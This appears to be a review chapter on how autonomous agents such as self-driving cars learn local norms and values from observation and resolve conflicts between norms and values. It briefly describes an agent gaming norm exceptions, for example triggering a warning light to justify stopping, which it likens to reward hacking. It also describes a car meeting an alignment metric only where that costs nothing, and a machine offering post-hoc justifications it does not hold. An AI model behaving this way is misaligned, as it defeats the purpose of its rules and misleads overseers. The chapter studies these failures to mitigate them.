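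In the full method, Cranefield and colleagues represent the world as a network whose points are situations and whose links are actions, so a plan is a route from a starting point to a goal. A candidate norm might require agents to pass through a certain point or forbid it, either always or only after they have visited some other point. The newcomer has to know, at least roughly, where each resident is heading and which routes are available. Suppose there are four equally good routes, two of which pass through a point that may be forbidden, and a resident takes one of the other two. If 99% of residents comply with norms, the probability of the resident taking that route is 0.99 × ½ + 0.01 × ¼, or about 0.50, if the norm exists and 0.25 if it doesn't. Seeing the resident take it therefore roughly doubles the odds that the norm exists. If none of the routes passed through that point, the resident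 had no opportunity to break the norm, and the odds don't change.

Cranefield and colleagues assume a 99% chance that somebody sees a breach, a 99% chance that a witness punishes it, and a 1% chance per step of a groundless punishment. Few real communities notice and punish breaches this reliably. With these settings, a sanction after a suspected breach multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 98, and the absence of a sanction divides them by about 50.

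They tested the method on a random network of 35 points and compared it with sanction mining and an earlier method by Oren and Meneguzzi that looks for situations residents always reach or always avoid. Precision was the share of the newcomer's plans that complied with the true norms. Recall was the share of truly compliant plans that the newcomer still considered open. The table gives both after 20 observations, averaged over 50 repetitions and rounded.

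| Chance that a resident breaks the norms | Bayesian (precision, recall) | Sanction mining (precision, recall) | Always or never (precision, recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65%, 96% | 45%, 5% | 0%, 0% |
| 30% | 67%, 85% | 5%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| 60% | 62%, 81% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 100% | 57%, 74% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The two older methods failed because they inferred too many prohibitions and obligations. At a 30% breach rate, sanction mining inferred about 7 norms after one observation and about 16 after twenty, by which point the newcomer had ruled out nearly everything it was allowed to do. Cranefield and colleagues concede that the comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because they wrote the true norms in the language that method uses.

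About a third of the Bayesian newcomer's plans still broke a norm, a rate that might be acceptable in a park but not in a car. When residents almost always complied, its precision was 63% after one observation and 65% after twenty, while recall rose from 43% to 96%. In that setting, watching mostly taught the newcomer what it was allowed to do and hardly reduced how often its plans broke a norm.

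The newcomer in these experiments also considered candidate norms one at a time, although real norms come in sets and one norm can make another redundant. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* approaches this problem with a standard technique for exploring more hypotheses than a computer could score individually.

### Landing on the convention in use

Some conventions need hardly any punishment. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, and once everyone else has picked a side, a driver has good reason to use the same one. A builder can look for such conventions by simulating traffic. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues trained simulated cars only to reach their destinations quickly without colliding. Seven kinds of social driving behaviour emerged, including obeying traffic signals and keeping to lanes.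 Noisy perception and crowded roads were crucial to this result. However, the rules that emerge in simulation, even sensible ones, may differ from those of the city where the real car will drive.

In self-play, agents learn by interacting with other agents that are learning at the same time. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, add a few observations of the host society to this training. The builder supplies a simulator with rewards and a small set of recordings, each of which pairs a situation with what a resident did in it. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), which addresses the same problem, also describes the method's input as paired data. A recording of a car swerving is therefore of little use if it doesn't show the pothole the car was avoiding.

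During training, the program adjusts each agent to increase

expected reward + λ × (sum of log π(a | s) over the recordings)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and λ is the weight on the recordings, which Lerer and Peysakhovich set to 1. The first term teaches the agent to do well alongside the others. The second pulls it towards what residents actually did.

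A few recordings can be enough if the residents have settled into an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that they have. There are far fewer equilibria than possible ways of behaving, so the newcomer needs only enough recordings to identify the right one and can learn the rest through self-play. Their proof covers a simpler kind of learning, in which two players take turns adopting the best reply to each other. In games where one player's move towards a convention makes the other more inclined to follow it, starting the players off with the recorded actions never makes the host's convention harder to reach, and with the right recording, more starting points lead to it.

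The recordings should influence the start of training more than the end. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. They will all settle on the same option. If the program forces one agent to choose A throughout, the other four can settle on B, a split that would not be stable in the original game. Reducing λ to zero over time removes this risk, although Lerer and Peysakhovich found that a constant weight worked in practice.

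The first experiment put ten agents on a grid of roads. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 separate training runs, some groups came to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent trained in one kind of group did badly when moved to the other. From 20 recordings, two from each resident, a newcomer learned which side to drive on and earned nearly as much as an agent that had trained with the group. An agent that only imitated the same 20 recordings could not drive well, because it had never learned what to do in situations they left out.

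In the second experiment, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so two agents from separate training runs could not understand each other. Imitation was enough for a new speaker, who only had to learn three symbols. It failed badly for a new listener, who also had to navigate. Self-play with relatively few recordings succeeded for the listener.

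The third experiment was a stag hunt, in which two agents can each gather plants for a sure reward of 1 or catch a stag together for 5 each. An agent that hunts alone gets nothing. Self-play without recordings never produced a pair of hunters, because gathering earns a higher reward while the partner is still bad at hunting. Lerer and Peysakhovich created a hunting resident by changing the rewards, then trained newcomers under the original rewards with recordings of that resident. The newcomers often learned to hunt, and earned more than pairs that had trained together without recordings. The host had a better convention than the newcomers would have found by themselves.

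The residents in all three experiments were trained programs, and none of them could gain by breaking a convention once the others followed it. Littering is different because, in a simulated park without punishers, dropping the wrapper saves a walk to the bin, so the reward term would favor behavior that conflicts with the recordings. The builder could add punishers to the simulator, but would first have to know what residents punish. The newcomer's training also ends before it enters the society, so it can't adjust if the convention changes, though Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest further training after entry.

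### Habits, rare situations and norms for some

The visitors who walked round the grass may simply have disliked wet shoes. Suppose the newcomer in the earlier illustration allows for this by assigning a belief of 0.1 to the norm, 0.1 to a mere habit under which visitors cross just as rarely, and 0.8 to neither. After five people walk round, the norm and the habit are each at about 0.41. Belief in the norm can't rise above 0.5 however many more do the same, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. If someone then crosses and a yell follows, belief in the norm rises to about 0.94.

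Cranefield and colleagues treated all routes to a goal as equally attractive in their experiments, so their newcomer would conclude that a muddy path everyone avoids is forbidden. To correct this, they propose weighting routes by how hard they are to take. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method does not distinguish habits from norms. This hardly matters for learning which side of the road to drive on, since the newcomer only needs to match the residents. But the newcomer might also copy quirks that nobody expects of it.

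Rare situations are hard for every method. If drivers in two cities behave alike at ordinary junctions and differ only in how they respond to a siren, a newcomer can't tell which city it is in from even thousands of observations without a siren. Lerer and Peysakhovich sampled their recordings at regular intervals, which yields few examples of unusual situations. A sanction miner has to wait until it sees somebody respond wrongly to a siren and somebody else object.

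When a norm binds only some members, a newcomer may break a rule that applies to it or follow one that doesn't. For example, a self-driving private car might watch a bus lane that taxis may use, and see five private cars stay out and five taxis drive in without any reaction. With the same invented probabilities as in the grass example, the car's belief that the lane is closed to everyone falls to about 1 in 45,000, so it enters and its owner gets a fine. If it had counted only private cars, its belief in a prohibition would have been 0.68. A taxi that relied on sanction mining would stay out of a lane it is allowed to use, because it would see that every fine follows entry into the lane and infer that entry is prohibited.

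A learner can handle norms that differ between groups by considering each group's norms separately, but this gives it more candidate norms to test and less evidence for each. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method records which agent took each action, so it can learn different behaviour for different roles, as it did for speakers and listeners. The builder still has to know which role the newcomer will have.

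Exceptions can depend on circumstances as well as on membership. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, proposes a pipeline for these cases called π-NoCCHIO. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, so penalising each breach can train it to avoid them. But Alcaraz objects that nobody can then tell exactly what the agent has learned, or which norm it will favour when two conflict. The pipeline therefore adds advisors that represent stakeholders and reason explicitly about whether a norm applies. In Jiminy, an earlier system on which Alcaraz builds, the stakeholders could include the user, law enforcement and the manufacturer.

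The advisors reason with arguments that can defeat each other. Suppose a norm forbids a taxi to stop on the road. The argument that a passenger is choking defeats the norm and creates an exception, but the argument that the taxi is on a level crossing defeats that exception. A reasoning engine determines which arguments survive in the current situation and supervises the learning agent's training.

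People usually have to write such norms and exceptions by hand, which limits how far the approach can scale. Alcaraz's second component is an algorithm that extracts arguments and the relations between them from the decisions based on them. Alcaraz compares it with a standard classifier on several datasets. The algorithm could recover exceptions that sanction mining would miss, but it requires examples of judgements about when a norm applies. A newcomer on the street mostly sees what people do, so it has to guess whether a driver who stopped had a good excuse.

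An agent that learns the exceptions may also learn to exploit them. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward without doing what its designer wanted. If the taxi may stop on the road whenever a warning light is on, it could learn to trigger the light. Alcaraz proposes a way to mitigate the problem and tests it in different settings. These vary in whether the agent or something outside it defeats the norm, and in whether the agent could have reached its goal while complying fully. In some settings, the agent also has a second goal that it can reach only by passing through a state that defeats the norm. An observer would then see the same actions whether the agent was legitimately pursuing the second goal or looking for a way around the norm.

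## Inferring the values behind the norms

A newcomer that has learned all the local norms can still meet a situation that none of them covers. Suppose a burst water main floods one lane of a street, and cars from both directions have to share the other. A self-driving car has learned by watching that drivers here let in one waiting car at each side street. If they do it out of courtesy, the car should probably alternate one for one with oncoming traffic. If they do it to keep the queue moving, the car should let several oncoming cars through at a time, since every change of direction wastes time. Both explanations fit everything the car has seen at the side streets, but they lead to different behaviour at the flood.

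A car that only imitates residents has nothing to copy here, so some researchers try to work out explicit values from people's choices, a task they call value learning.

### How much a choice reveals

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a resident picks between two ways of passing a parked van. Option A scores 4 on speed and 1 on courtesy, and option B scores 2 and 4. If c is the resident's weight on courtesy, the weight on speed is 1 − c, and the totals are:

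A: 4(1 − c) + 1c = 4 − 3c

B: 2(1 − c) + 4c = 2 + 2c

B has the higher total when c is above 0.4. Like the driver's choice to wait behind the delivery van, choosing B sets only a lower limit on the weight. A resident with c at 0.45 would choose B despite caring more about speed.

A second choice narrows the range. Option C scores 5 on speed and 1 on courtesy, and option D scores 2 and 3. C wins when c is below 0.6, so if the same resident chooses C, the weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A third choice helps only if its tipping point falls inside that range. A choice with a tipping point of 0.8 would add nothing, because every weight in the range leads to the same decision. Even well-chosen observations only shrink the range, and infinitely many value systems still fit.

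This is an identifiability problem, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer. It matters because the remaining candidates can disagree in new situations. Suppose the flooded street offers a choice between an option that scores 4 on speed and 2 on courtesy and another that scores 2 on speed and 4 on courtesy. The preferred option changes at a weight of 0.5, so residents with weights of 0.45 and 0.55, who have made identical choices so far, would now choose differently. The newcomer wanted to know the values so that they could guide it in new situations, where the remaining uncertainty can lead it to choose wrongly.

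The range also depends on the scores. If one group of residents gives B a courtesy score of 3 instead of 4, that group's tipping point moves from 0.4 to 0.5. A member of that group with a weight of 0.45 then chooses A, and an observer who scores B at 4 concludes that the weight is below 0.4, mistaking a disagreement about what courtesy means for one about how much it matters.

### Learning the scores, then the weights

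Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by learning the groundings and the weights separately. They model the environment as a multi-objective Markov decision process, which consists of the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and a separate reward for each value. ("Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current situation and action.) A trajectory's alignment with a value is the sum of that value's rewards along it.

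Their running example is a driver who counts efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability. A short route through the congested city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. With efficiency counted twice, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the highway although it is slower. An observer who assumed that people follow their most important value would wrongly conclude that this driver values sustainability more. If the two weights add up to one, any driver who gives efficiency a weight below about 0.73 takes the highway.

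To learn the groundings, the method needs people who can compare two trajectories by one value at a time and say how strongly one beats the other. It expresses the strength as a number between 0 and 1:

y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′))

where A(τ) and A(τ′) are the two trajectories' alignments with the value. Equal alignments give 0.5, and a one-point advantage gives about 0.73. A neural network adjusts its rewards until its predictions match these numbers. Few people could state such figures directly, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each trajectory on a scale and calculating y from the ratings.

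Watching someone pursue the value perfectly would be a poor substitute for comparisons between trajectories. If a driver always takes the safest of three routes, an observer can't tell which of the other two is safer. The strength of each preference is also needed, because the driver in the example took the highway for the amount of fuel it saved. If the network matches every comparison exactly, and the comparisons link all the trajectories in a chain, its scores for a value differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect how the trajectories rank.

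Inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights by searching for a reward that would explain the agent's behaviour. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour (if every action earned zero, any behaviour would be optimal), but fixing the groundings leaves only the weights to find. The program starts with trial weights, computes how an agent with those weights would behave, and compares how often that agent and the real one take each action in each situation. If the real agent evacuates a building more often, the program increases the weight on the value that evacuation serves. It repeats this process until the frequencies match.

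### Firefighters and drivers in simulation

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried the method in two simulations. In a burning high-rise with 1,200 possible situations, firefighters weigh professionalism (good practice, such as preparing equipment) against proximity (saving lives above all else). In a network of 714 road segments from Shanghai, drivers weigh sustainability (fuel used), comfort (slower roads count as more comfortable) and efficiency (travel time). They trained the groundings on 10,000 comparisons for the firefighters and 7,000 for the drivers. With the same weights applied, the learned and true groundings ranked more than 98% of random pairs of trajectories the same way for the firefighters, and all of them for the drivers.

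The program also recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. An agent with 0.4 on professionalism and 0.6 on proximity came out at 0.401 and 0.601. It did worse with some drivers:

| One driver's weights | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

The learned weights nevertheless produced the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties. In this network, cars burn less fuel on faster roads, so a driver who wants to save time chooses much the same routes as one who also wants to save fuel. On random pairs of routes, including poor ones, the learned weights gave the wrong preference about 5% of the time. The error could grow if fuel use and travel time were no longer linked. A newcomer using the learned weights would then expect this driver to give up a little time for a greener route, but the driver would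 refuse because they put no weight on sustainability.

The firefighters' better result may come partly from their inconsistency. They were programmed to take better actions more often, but not always, so how often they chose each action indicated how close a decision was. The drivers always took their best route, so their choices didn't provide this information. If the resident at the parked van chose in a similar way to the firefighters, using the exponential formula above, they would choose option B 56% of the time with a courtesy weight of 0.45 and 92% of the time with a weight of 0.9. Repeated observations of that single decision could then distinguish the two weights.

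A real newcomer would have a harder time. The researchers gave the program each agent's complete policy, which is equivalent to unlimited observation, rather than a sample of its trips. The agents' behavior also matched the model's assumptions exactly. The experiments compare true with learned groundings but don't test a rival method, so they can't show whether another approach would have done better.

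### Several value systems in one society

A newcomer to a city would take too long to learn every resident's weights individually. In their paper on whole societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead assign each member to one cluster. All clusters share the same grounding, but each has its own weights.

Three measures assess such a sorting. Coherence is the share of members' judgements about single values that the shared grounding reproduces. Representativeness is the share of a member's overall preferences that the cluster's weights reproduce, averaged over the members. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree, so it is low when two clusters are nearly the same. A separate cluster for everyone would represent each member well but would not summarise the group. The program therefore looks for the most coherent grounding and, given that grounding,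 tries to minimise (1 − representativeness)/(1 + conciseness).

To do this, it puts each member in the cluster that best predicts that member's answers, adjusts the weights and the grounding to fit the new membership, and repeats. Occasional random changes help it escape poor groupings. At the same time, it trains a way of behaving for each cluster and has members compare the resulting trajectories, because a grounding that fits old comparisons may be wrong about behaviour they didn't include.

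The researchers tested this on 15 simulated firefighters with five value systems and on 28 driving agents with 14 value systems. The driving agents cross a grid by car and care about arriving, pedestrians' safety and a comfortable ride. The researchers compared the method with their own earlier version, which has no follow-up questions, and with PbMORL, an existing method that learns several objectives from preferences but doesn't look for clusters. For PbMORL, they spread candidate weights evenly and gave each agent the weights that fit it best. The table shows averages over ten runs, on comparisons the researchers held back from the initial training data. Coherence is also averaged over the values.

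| Test | Method | Coherence | Representativeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | Earlier version | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Firefighters | New method | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Car | Earlier version | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Car | PbMORL | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Car | New method | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

The new method used four or five clusters for the firefighters and four to six for the car, where the true number was 14. About five value systems could reproduce 91% of the preferences of agents who held 14 between them, so many of the differences between those agents rarely affected a comparison.

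With the firefighters, the earlier version of the method predicted 92% of the agents' preferences, yet the behaviour trained on its rewards was incompetent by the agents' own standards. A newcomer could likewise predict correctly, nine times out of ten, which of two actions its hosts would prefer and still act badly, because training steers it towards situations where its picture of their values is wrong. The new method's firefighters behaved much better, although only 47% of the clusters' policies were exactly optimal.

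In some runs, the new method also found two clusters with different preferences whose best policies were the same. A newcomer that only watched could not tell those groups apart. The method distinguishes them by asking agents to compare pairs of trajectories. In the published settings for the firefighters, each of 11 agents compares 300 pairs after every 500 of the 200,000 training steps, or about 1.3 million comparisons in total. Residents would tire of answering so many questions, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues agree that real applications need far fewer.

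### Whose values are the host's?

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence about real people, from a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each chose between two routes nine times. The paper assumes that three values guided their choices: saving time, saving money and comfort (fewer changes and shorter gaps between trains).

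A single value system, with nearly all its weight on comfort, matched 80.7% of the choices. Three clusters matched 84.5%:

| Cluster | Travellers (average of ten runs) | Time | Cost | Comfort | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

If a newly arrived booking agent is told to follow "the host's values" and adopts the single best-fitting value system, it will follow the comfort-loving majority and put people in a hurry on slow trains. It could instead average the clusters' weights in proportion to their size, which gives roughly 0.18 for time, 0.13 for cost and 0.69 for comfort, but none of the three groups has weights like those. For a service that deals with one customer at a time, it makes more sense to work out which cluster the customer belongs to,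 though that requires seeing several choices from someone it has only just met. A norm that binds everybody can't be tailored to each group, so the groups would have to combine their value systems or let one prevail.

The gain from clustering is modest, at about four percentage points. Some of what is labelled comfort in the table may also be whatever made the predictions work. In 28% of the comparisons, one route had fewer changes and the other had shorter gaps between trains. The researchers didn't specify which of these was more comfortable, and they think the program may have ranked them in whatever way fit the choices.

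The clusters may also reflect circumstances. Business travellers made up 9% of the sample but 23% of the time cluster. Perhaps someone with a meeting to reach, and an employer who pays for the ticket, simply chooses the faster train. That is a simpler explanation than people who value time going into business. The same person might land in the comfort cluster on a weekend trip. The survey records only one purpose for each traveller, so it can't show which explanation is right. In their work on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest letting the weights depend on context, as for a driver who usually favours efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas.

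### Fear, habit and error

Inferring values this way assumes that people choose what their values favour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explicitly assume that other considerations, such as personal needs and goals, only break ties. An observer who relies on this assumption will misread the values of any resident who acted for a different reason.

A resident may also act courteously out of fear of a sanction. Suppose a resident with a courtesy weight of 0.3 would normally choose option A at the parked van, with a total of 3.1 against 2.6 for B. If police sometimes fine drivers who choose A, and the expected fine lowers A's total by 1 point to 2.1, the resident chooses B. A newcomer that doesn't know about the fine infers a courtesy weight above 0.4. One that does know moves the tipping point to 0.2 and correctly infers only that the weight is above 0.2. The first newcomer's mistake would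 become apparent when the police left and the resident started choosing A.

The decision process can represent such a fine because breaking a norm can lead to different situations depending on whether anyone detects the breach. But the fine affects the agent's total only if punishment scores worse on one of the listed values. If the list contains only speed and courtesy, a fine that costs money but takes no time would have no effect in the model, and the program would have to attribute the resident's caution to courtesy. The newcomer also has to know how often residents expect to be caught, which may differ from how often they are caught.

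A habit can be mistaken for a very strong value. If roadworks end and option A's speed score rises from 4 to 10, choosing B makes sense only for someone with a courtesy weight above 0.73. A resident who keeps choosing B out of habit will therefore seem to value courtesy more as A improves. Asking the resident might help, since comparing the two options may lead them to notice that their old choice no longer suits them.

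Errors are easier to notice, because they can make it impossible to find weights that fit every choice. If the resident who chose B over A also makes a choice that requires a courtesy weight below 0.3, no single weight can explain both choices. Probabilistic methods can tolerate some inconsistency by treating a choice as likely rather than certain. But about 15% of the Swiss travellers' choices still didn't match the value system of their own cluster. Some of these choices were probably mistakes, but others may reflect a value that the researchers didn't list, such as a pleasant view, or a way of weighing values that no fixed set of weights can capture. A newcomer that dismisses them all as mistakes could miss something its hosts care about.

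## Detecting a conflict and choosing whether to comply

Even after the self-driving car has learned the second city's norms and has a fair idea of the values behind them, it may face three kinds of conflict. Two norms may require incompatible actions, a norm may conflict with one of the car's own values, or the car and the people around it may rank the possible outcomes differently. An agent built only to obey can face only the first kind, because the other two require an agent to have values of its own.

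### Two norms that overlap

*Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman, 2008) treats each norm as covering a range of actions, so an obligation and a prohibition conflict where their ranges overlap. In the paper's example, one norm obliges an agent to place a sensor on a grid where X is between 10 and 50 and Y between 5 and 45. Another forbids placing the same sensor where X is between 5 and 60 and Y between 15 and 40. The norms conflict where X is between 10 and 50 and Y between 15 and 40. A program can find this region by checking that both norms can apply to the same agent, role and action, that some position satisfies both sets of limits, and that the norms are in force at the same time.

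An agent can sometimes comply with both norms even when they overlap. For simplicity, Vasconcelos and colleagues treat the obligation as covering every position in its range, although they note that obligations normally require only some action of the right kind. If one sensor anywhere in the range is enough, the agent can put it at X = 20 and Y = 10 and comply with both norms. A newcomer that asked for help at every overlap would ask much more often than it needed to.

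The test also misses conflicts between norms that mention different actions. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a rescue in which a commander must evacuate stranded aid workers. Other norms forbid the commander's team to share intelligence from its drones and forbid helicopters to fly in bad weather. These norms conflict only when the weather turns bad, because the commander then has to rely on a partner's troops and land-based helicopters, which means sharing the intelligence. To detect this conflict in advance, a program needs to know which actions involve which others. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to establish in real life, and a newcomer will find it harder still because it knows less about how the host society works than the society's members do.

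Vasconcelos and colleagues resolve a conflict by trimming one of the norms. In the sensor example, they cut the prohibition down to two strips, with X from 5 up to 10 and from just over 50 to 60. A policy determines which norm to trim, for example the older one or the one from the weaker authority. A new norm that conflicts with n existing norms, each with c limits, may split into cⁿ pieces. Ten norms with three limits each would give 59,049, though Vasconcelos and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice. Joyce (2025), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, looks for a way to keep the most important and most relevant norms when they can't all apply.

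A newcomer has no authority to narrow the host's norms. When two norms conflict, it can follow the one the host ranks higher, if it knows the ranking. Otherwise, it has to choose which one to break.

### Norms and values that clash

A negative score on the alignment formula, or one well below that of a plausible alternative, can be a sign that a norm clashes with one of a newcomer's values. But a norm with a good average score can still be wrong in a particular case. A ban on crossing the solid centre line probably makes a road safer, but if a cyclist falls in front of a car, keeping to the lane could kill them. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) offers a test of whether a single action, in a given situation, raises or lowers each value. If the action raises one value and lowers another, the two conflict in that situation. Buying a flimsy plastic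 table for $100 instead of a sturdy wooden one for $200 serves frugality but works against quality. If the shop then halves the price of the wooden table, buying it serves both values.

Some pairs of values conflict whatever anyone does. Chhogyal and colleagues call these pairs inherently conflicting, and give the example of a free market economy and a regulated one. They define two parties' value sets as conflicting if one contains a value and the other contains its inherent opposite. A newcomer could check for this before entering, since the check needs only the two lists of values.

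Passing the check guarantees very little agreement. Frugality and quality are not inherent opposites, so a thrifty booking agent and a customer who loves comfort would pass but disagree about almost every hotel. The check also doesn't account for how values are ranked, so two parties with the same values in opposite orders always pass. To catch these cases, the newcomer can apply both value systems to the available actions and see whether they favour different ones. By this test, the newcomer and the local drivers conflicted at the delivery van, but two parties whose weights differ less may have no conflict there.

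### Conflicts that depend on beliefs

The tests so far assume that the agent knows what its actions will lead to, but on a road that usually depends on what somebody else is about to do. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette et al., 2025) therefore defines a conflict as a situation in which agents, given their beliefs, cannot find a dominant strategy, meaning one that meets their goals better than every alternative.

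In their example, two vehicles approach a narrowing road at the same moment. Each has the goals of proceeding and of avoiding a collision. One car's prospects look like this:

| The car's choice | The other vehicle yields | The other vehicle proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Gets through safely | Collision |
| Yield | Safe, but both are waiting | Safe, but has to wait |

Proceeding is better in the first column and yielding is better in the second, so neither choice dominates. If the car has good reason to believe that the other vehicle will yield, it can ignore the second column and proceed. A local convention can provide that reason. If drivers in the host city always give way to whoever is coming uphill, two residents may meet at the gap without conflict. A newcomer that doesn't know the convention faces a conflict there, and one that brings a different convention from home may see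 no conflict and drive into the gap.

The model comes from *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), which defines conflict slightly differently. Two agents with complete information are in conflict if each could achieve its goals with the other's help but no joint plan achieves both sets of goals. By that definition, the narrowing road is a conflict only if "proceed" means going through without stopping. If the goal is to get through eventually, the vehicles can take turns. Whether the program reports a conflict therefore depends partly on how the builder has written the goal.

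Damm and colleagues also show how a conflict can exist purely in an agent's beliefs. A car must change lanes to avoid an obstacle while another car approaches from behind in the next lane. The first car prefers to pull out behind a fast car but ahead of a slow one. Its radar indicates that the other car is fast, but its lidar indicates that it is slow, and no single plan suits both possibilities. If the other car reports that it is fast, and the first car trusts that report above its own sensors, waiting for it to pass becomes a safe plan and the conflict disappears. If not, the cars can share plans and goals, and finally negotiate over which goals to drop, giving up more privacy or freedom at each step. A human driver with no data link can't exchange this information, so the newcomer would have to infer the driver's plans from brake lights and speed.

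Newcomers may more often make the opposite mistake and miss a real conflict. Rakow and colleagues imagine a prototype car whose goals are to save time and to avoid making vulnerable road users uncomfortable. It overtakes cyclists closely but legally, and because it can't detect that they feel intimidated, it doesn't believe there is a conflict. Its designers could remove the conflict by giving the car a way to recognise discomfort, disabling close overtaking, or giving less weight to saving time.

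If the car logs only its speed and distance, its designers may be unable to explain a cyclist's complaint, because the real problem could be water splashing up from a wet road. Rakow and colleagues suggest adding such details to the log after a complaint and refining the model until it explains the conflict. This works only if cyclists complain to somebody who can change the car.

Rakow and colleagues model a conflict within a single agent, such as a car, by introducing an imaginary second agent, E, whose goals stand for the car's moral and social obligations. E can't obstruct the car, so the car can always disregard it. They leave open how often the car may do so before it counts as misaligned. One of their suggestions is to require a pattern, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. But a car could meet that target on quiet roads, where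 gentle driving takes no extra time, and still ignore the environment whenever the two goals conflicted.

### Deciding, asking and handing over

Rakow and colleagues distinguish three things that can happen once an agent has detected a conflict. In resolution, the agent chooses or carries out an action that deals with the conflict. In delegation, it assigns responsibility for the decision to an outside authority, such as a driver or a remote operator. Transfer is the practical handover of control.

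One example is a car on a highway that may trade off lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic, none of which outranks the others by default. The driver allows the journey to take up to 20% longer. If the trip should last an hour (a figure added here for illustration), the limit is 72 minutes. The car can resolve a conflict itself by slowing down to let others merge, as long as it expects to stay within the limit. If it becomes 85% confident that the trip will take longer, it asks the driver what to do. If it becomes 70% confident that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands over control. The lower threshold for a handover makes sense if an unnecessary handover is less dangerous than a late one.

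Rakow and colleagues call such a set of conditions and priorities a value-aligned operational design domain. It extends an engineering concept, the operational design domain, which specifies the road types, weather and other conditions in which a vehicle can operate safely. They propose it as a design and report no experiments.

Asking takes time, so the car also has to estimate the last moment at which an answer would be useful and prepare a fallback manoeuvre. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), an account by the same researchers, describes a dog running into the road. The car has a fraction of a second to swerve towards an oncoming car that might make room, hit the roadside barrier or injure the dog. No passenger could answer in that time, so the builder has to set the priorities in advance. (The article considers only material damage to be at risk in the first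 two options, which seems optimistic for a swerve towards an oncoming car.)

Even with plenty of time, a newcomer may not have the right person to ask. An operator in the builder's home city knows what the builder wants but may not know what local drivers expect, while a resident who knows the custom has no authority over the car.

The newcomer might also stay out. A car can avoid areas where it expects conflicts it can't handle, as Waymo's cars now avoid the Shoreditch street where residents complained. The car has to decide early, because it can't avoid a junction it is already crossing. The people in the area also lose whatever service the newcomer would have provided.

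### Arguing for a breach

Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in Villata's collection, note that designers can build norms into an agent's decision-making so that it always complies. But such an agent has no good option when two norms conflict, or when an emergency arises that the norm's writers did not foresee.

An agent can use value-based argumentation to decide when to make an exception. An argument for an action consists of the result the action would bring about and the value that result would serve. An objection is also based on a value, and it defeats the argument unless the agent ranks the argument's value above the objection's.

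In the earlier example of the van beside the solid line, the argument for crossing is that the car would make progress. If traffic is coming the other way, crossing is unsafe, and a car that ranks safety above progress waits. If the road is visibly clear, the safety objection has no factual basis and the car crosses. The car could also get past by driving along the pavement, but somebody might step out of a doorway, so safety defeats the argument for that route even when the road is clear. The method therefore determines both whether and how to break the norm.

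The car in the first version of this example waited because its builder had given legality a separate weight. A car built to value only the law's purpose would cross when the road was clear. The builder has to decide whether obeying the law matters in itself, perhaps because other drivers rely on it. The ranking of values also matters, because if progress ranked above safety, the same method would send the car into oncoming traffic and produce a justification for it.

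Ceci and Bianculli, in *Beyond the Digital Judge*, argue that this kind of framework, which researchers have mostly used to model judgments after the event, could also represent the decision whether to comply. Unlike a judge, who considers established facts, the agent has to act on incomplete information. It may also see no breach at all. In one of their cases, a doctor helps patients to die in a country where this is a crime unless the sole purpose is to reduce pain. He argues that he meant to end suffering, and several trials end in acquittal. The court convicts him after he gives a lethal injection himself and publicly confesses.

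Ceci and Bianculli add that people often defend an action in court with whatever interpretation makes it lawful, even one they don't share. A machine could do the same, so an explanation generated afterwards would be weak evidence of why it acted. A record made before the action would be better evidence. The explanations that Rakow and colleagues propose could provide such a record, because they cover the car's intended manoeuvre, its goal and its prediction of what the other party will do.

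### Pricing a breach

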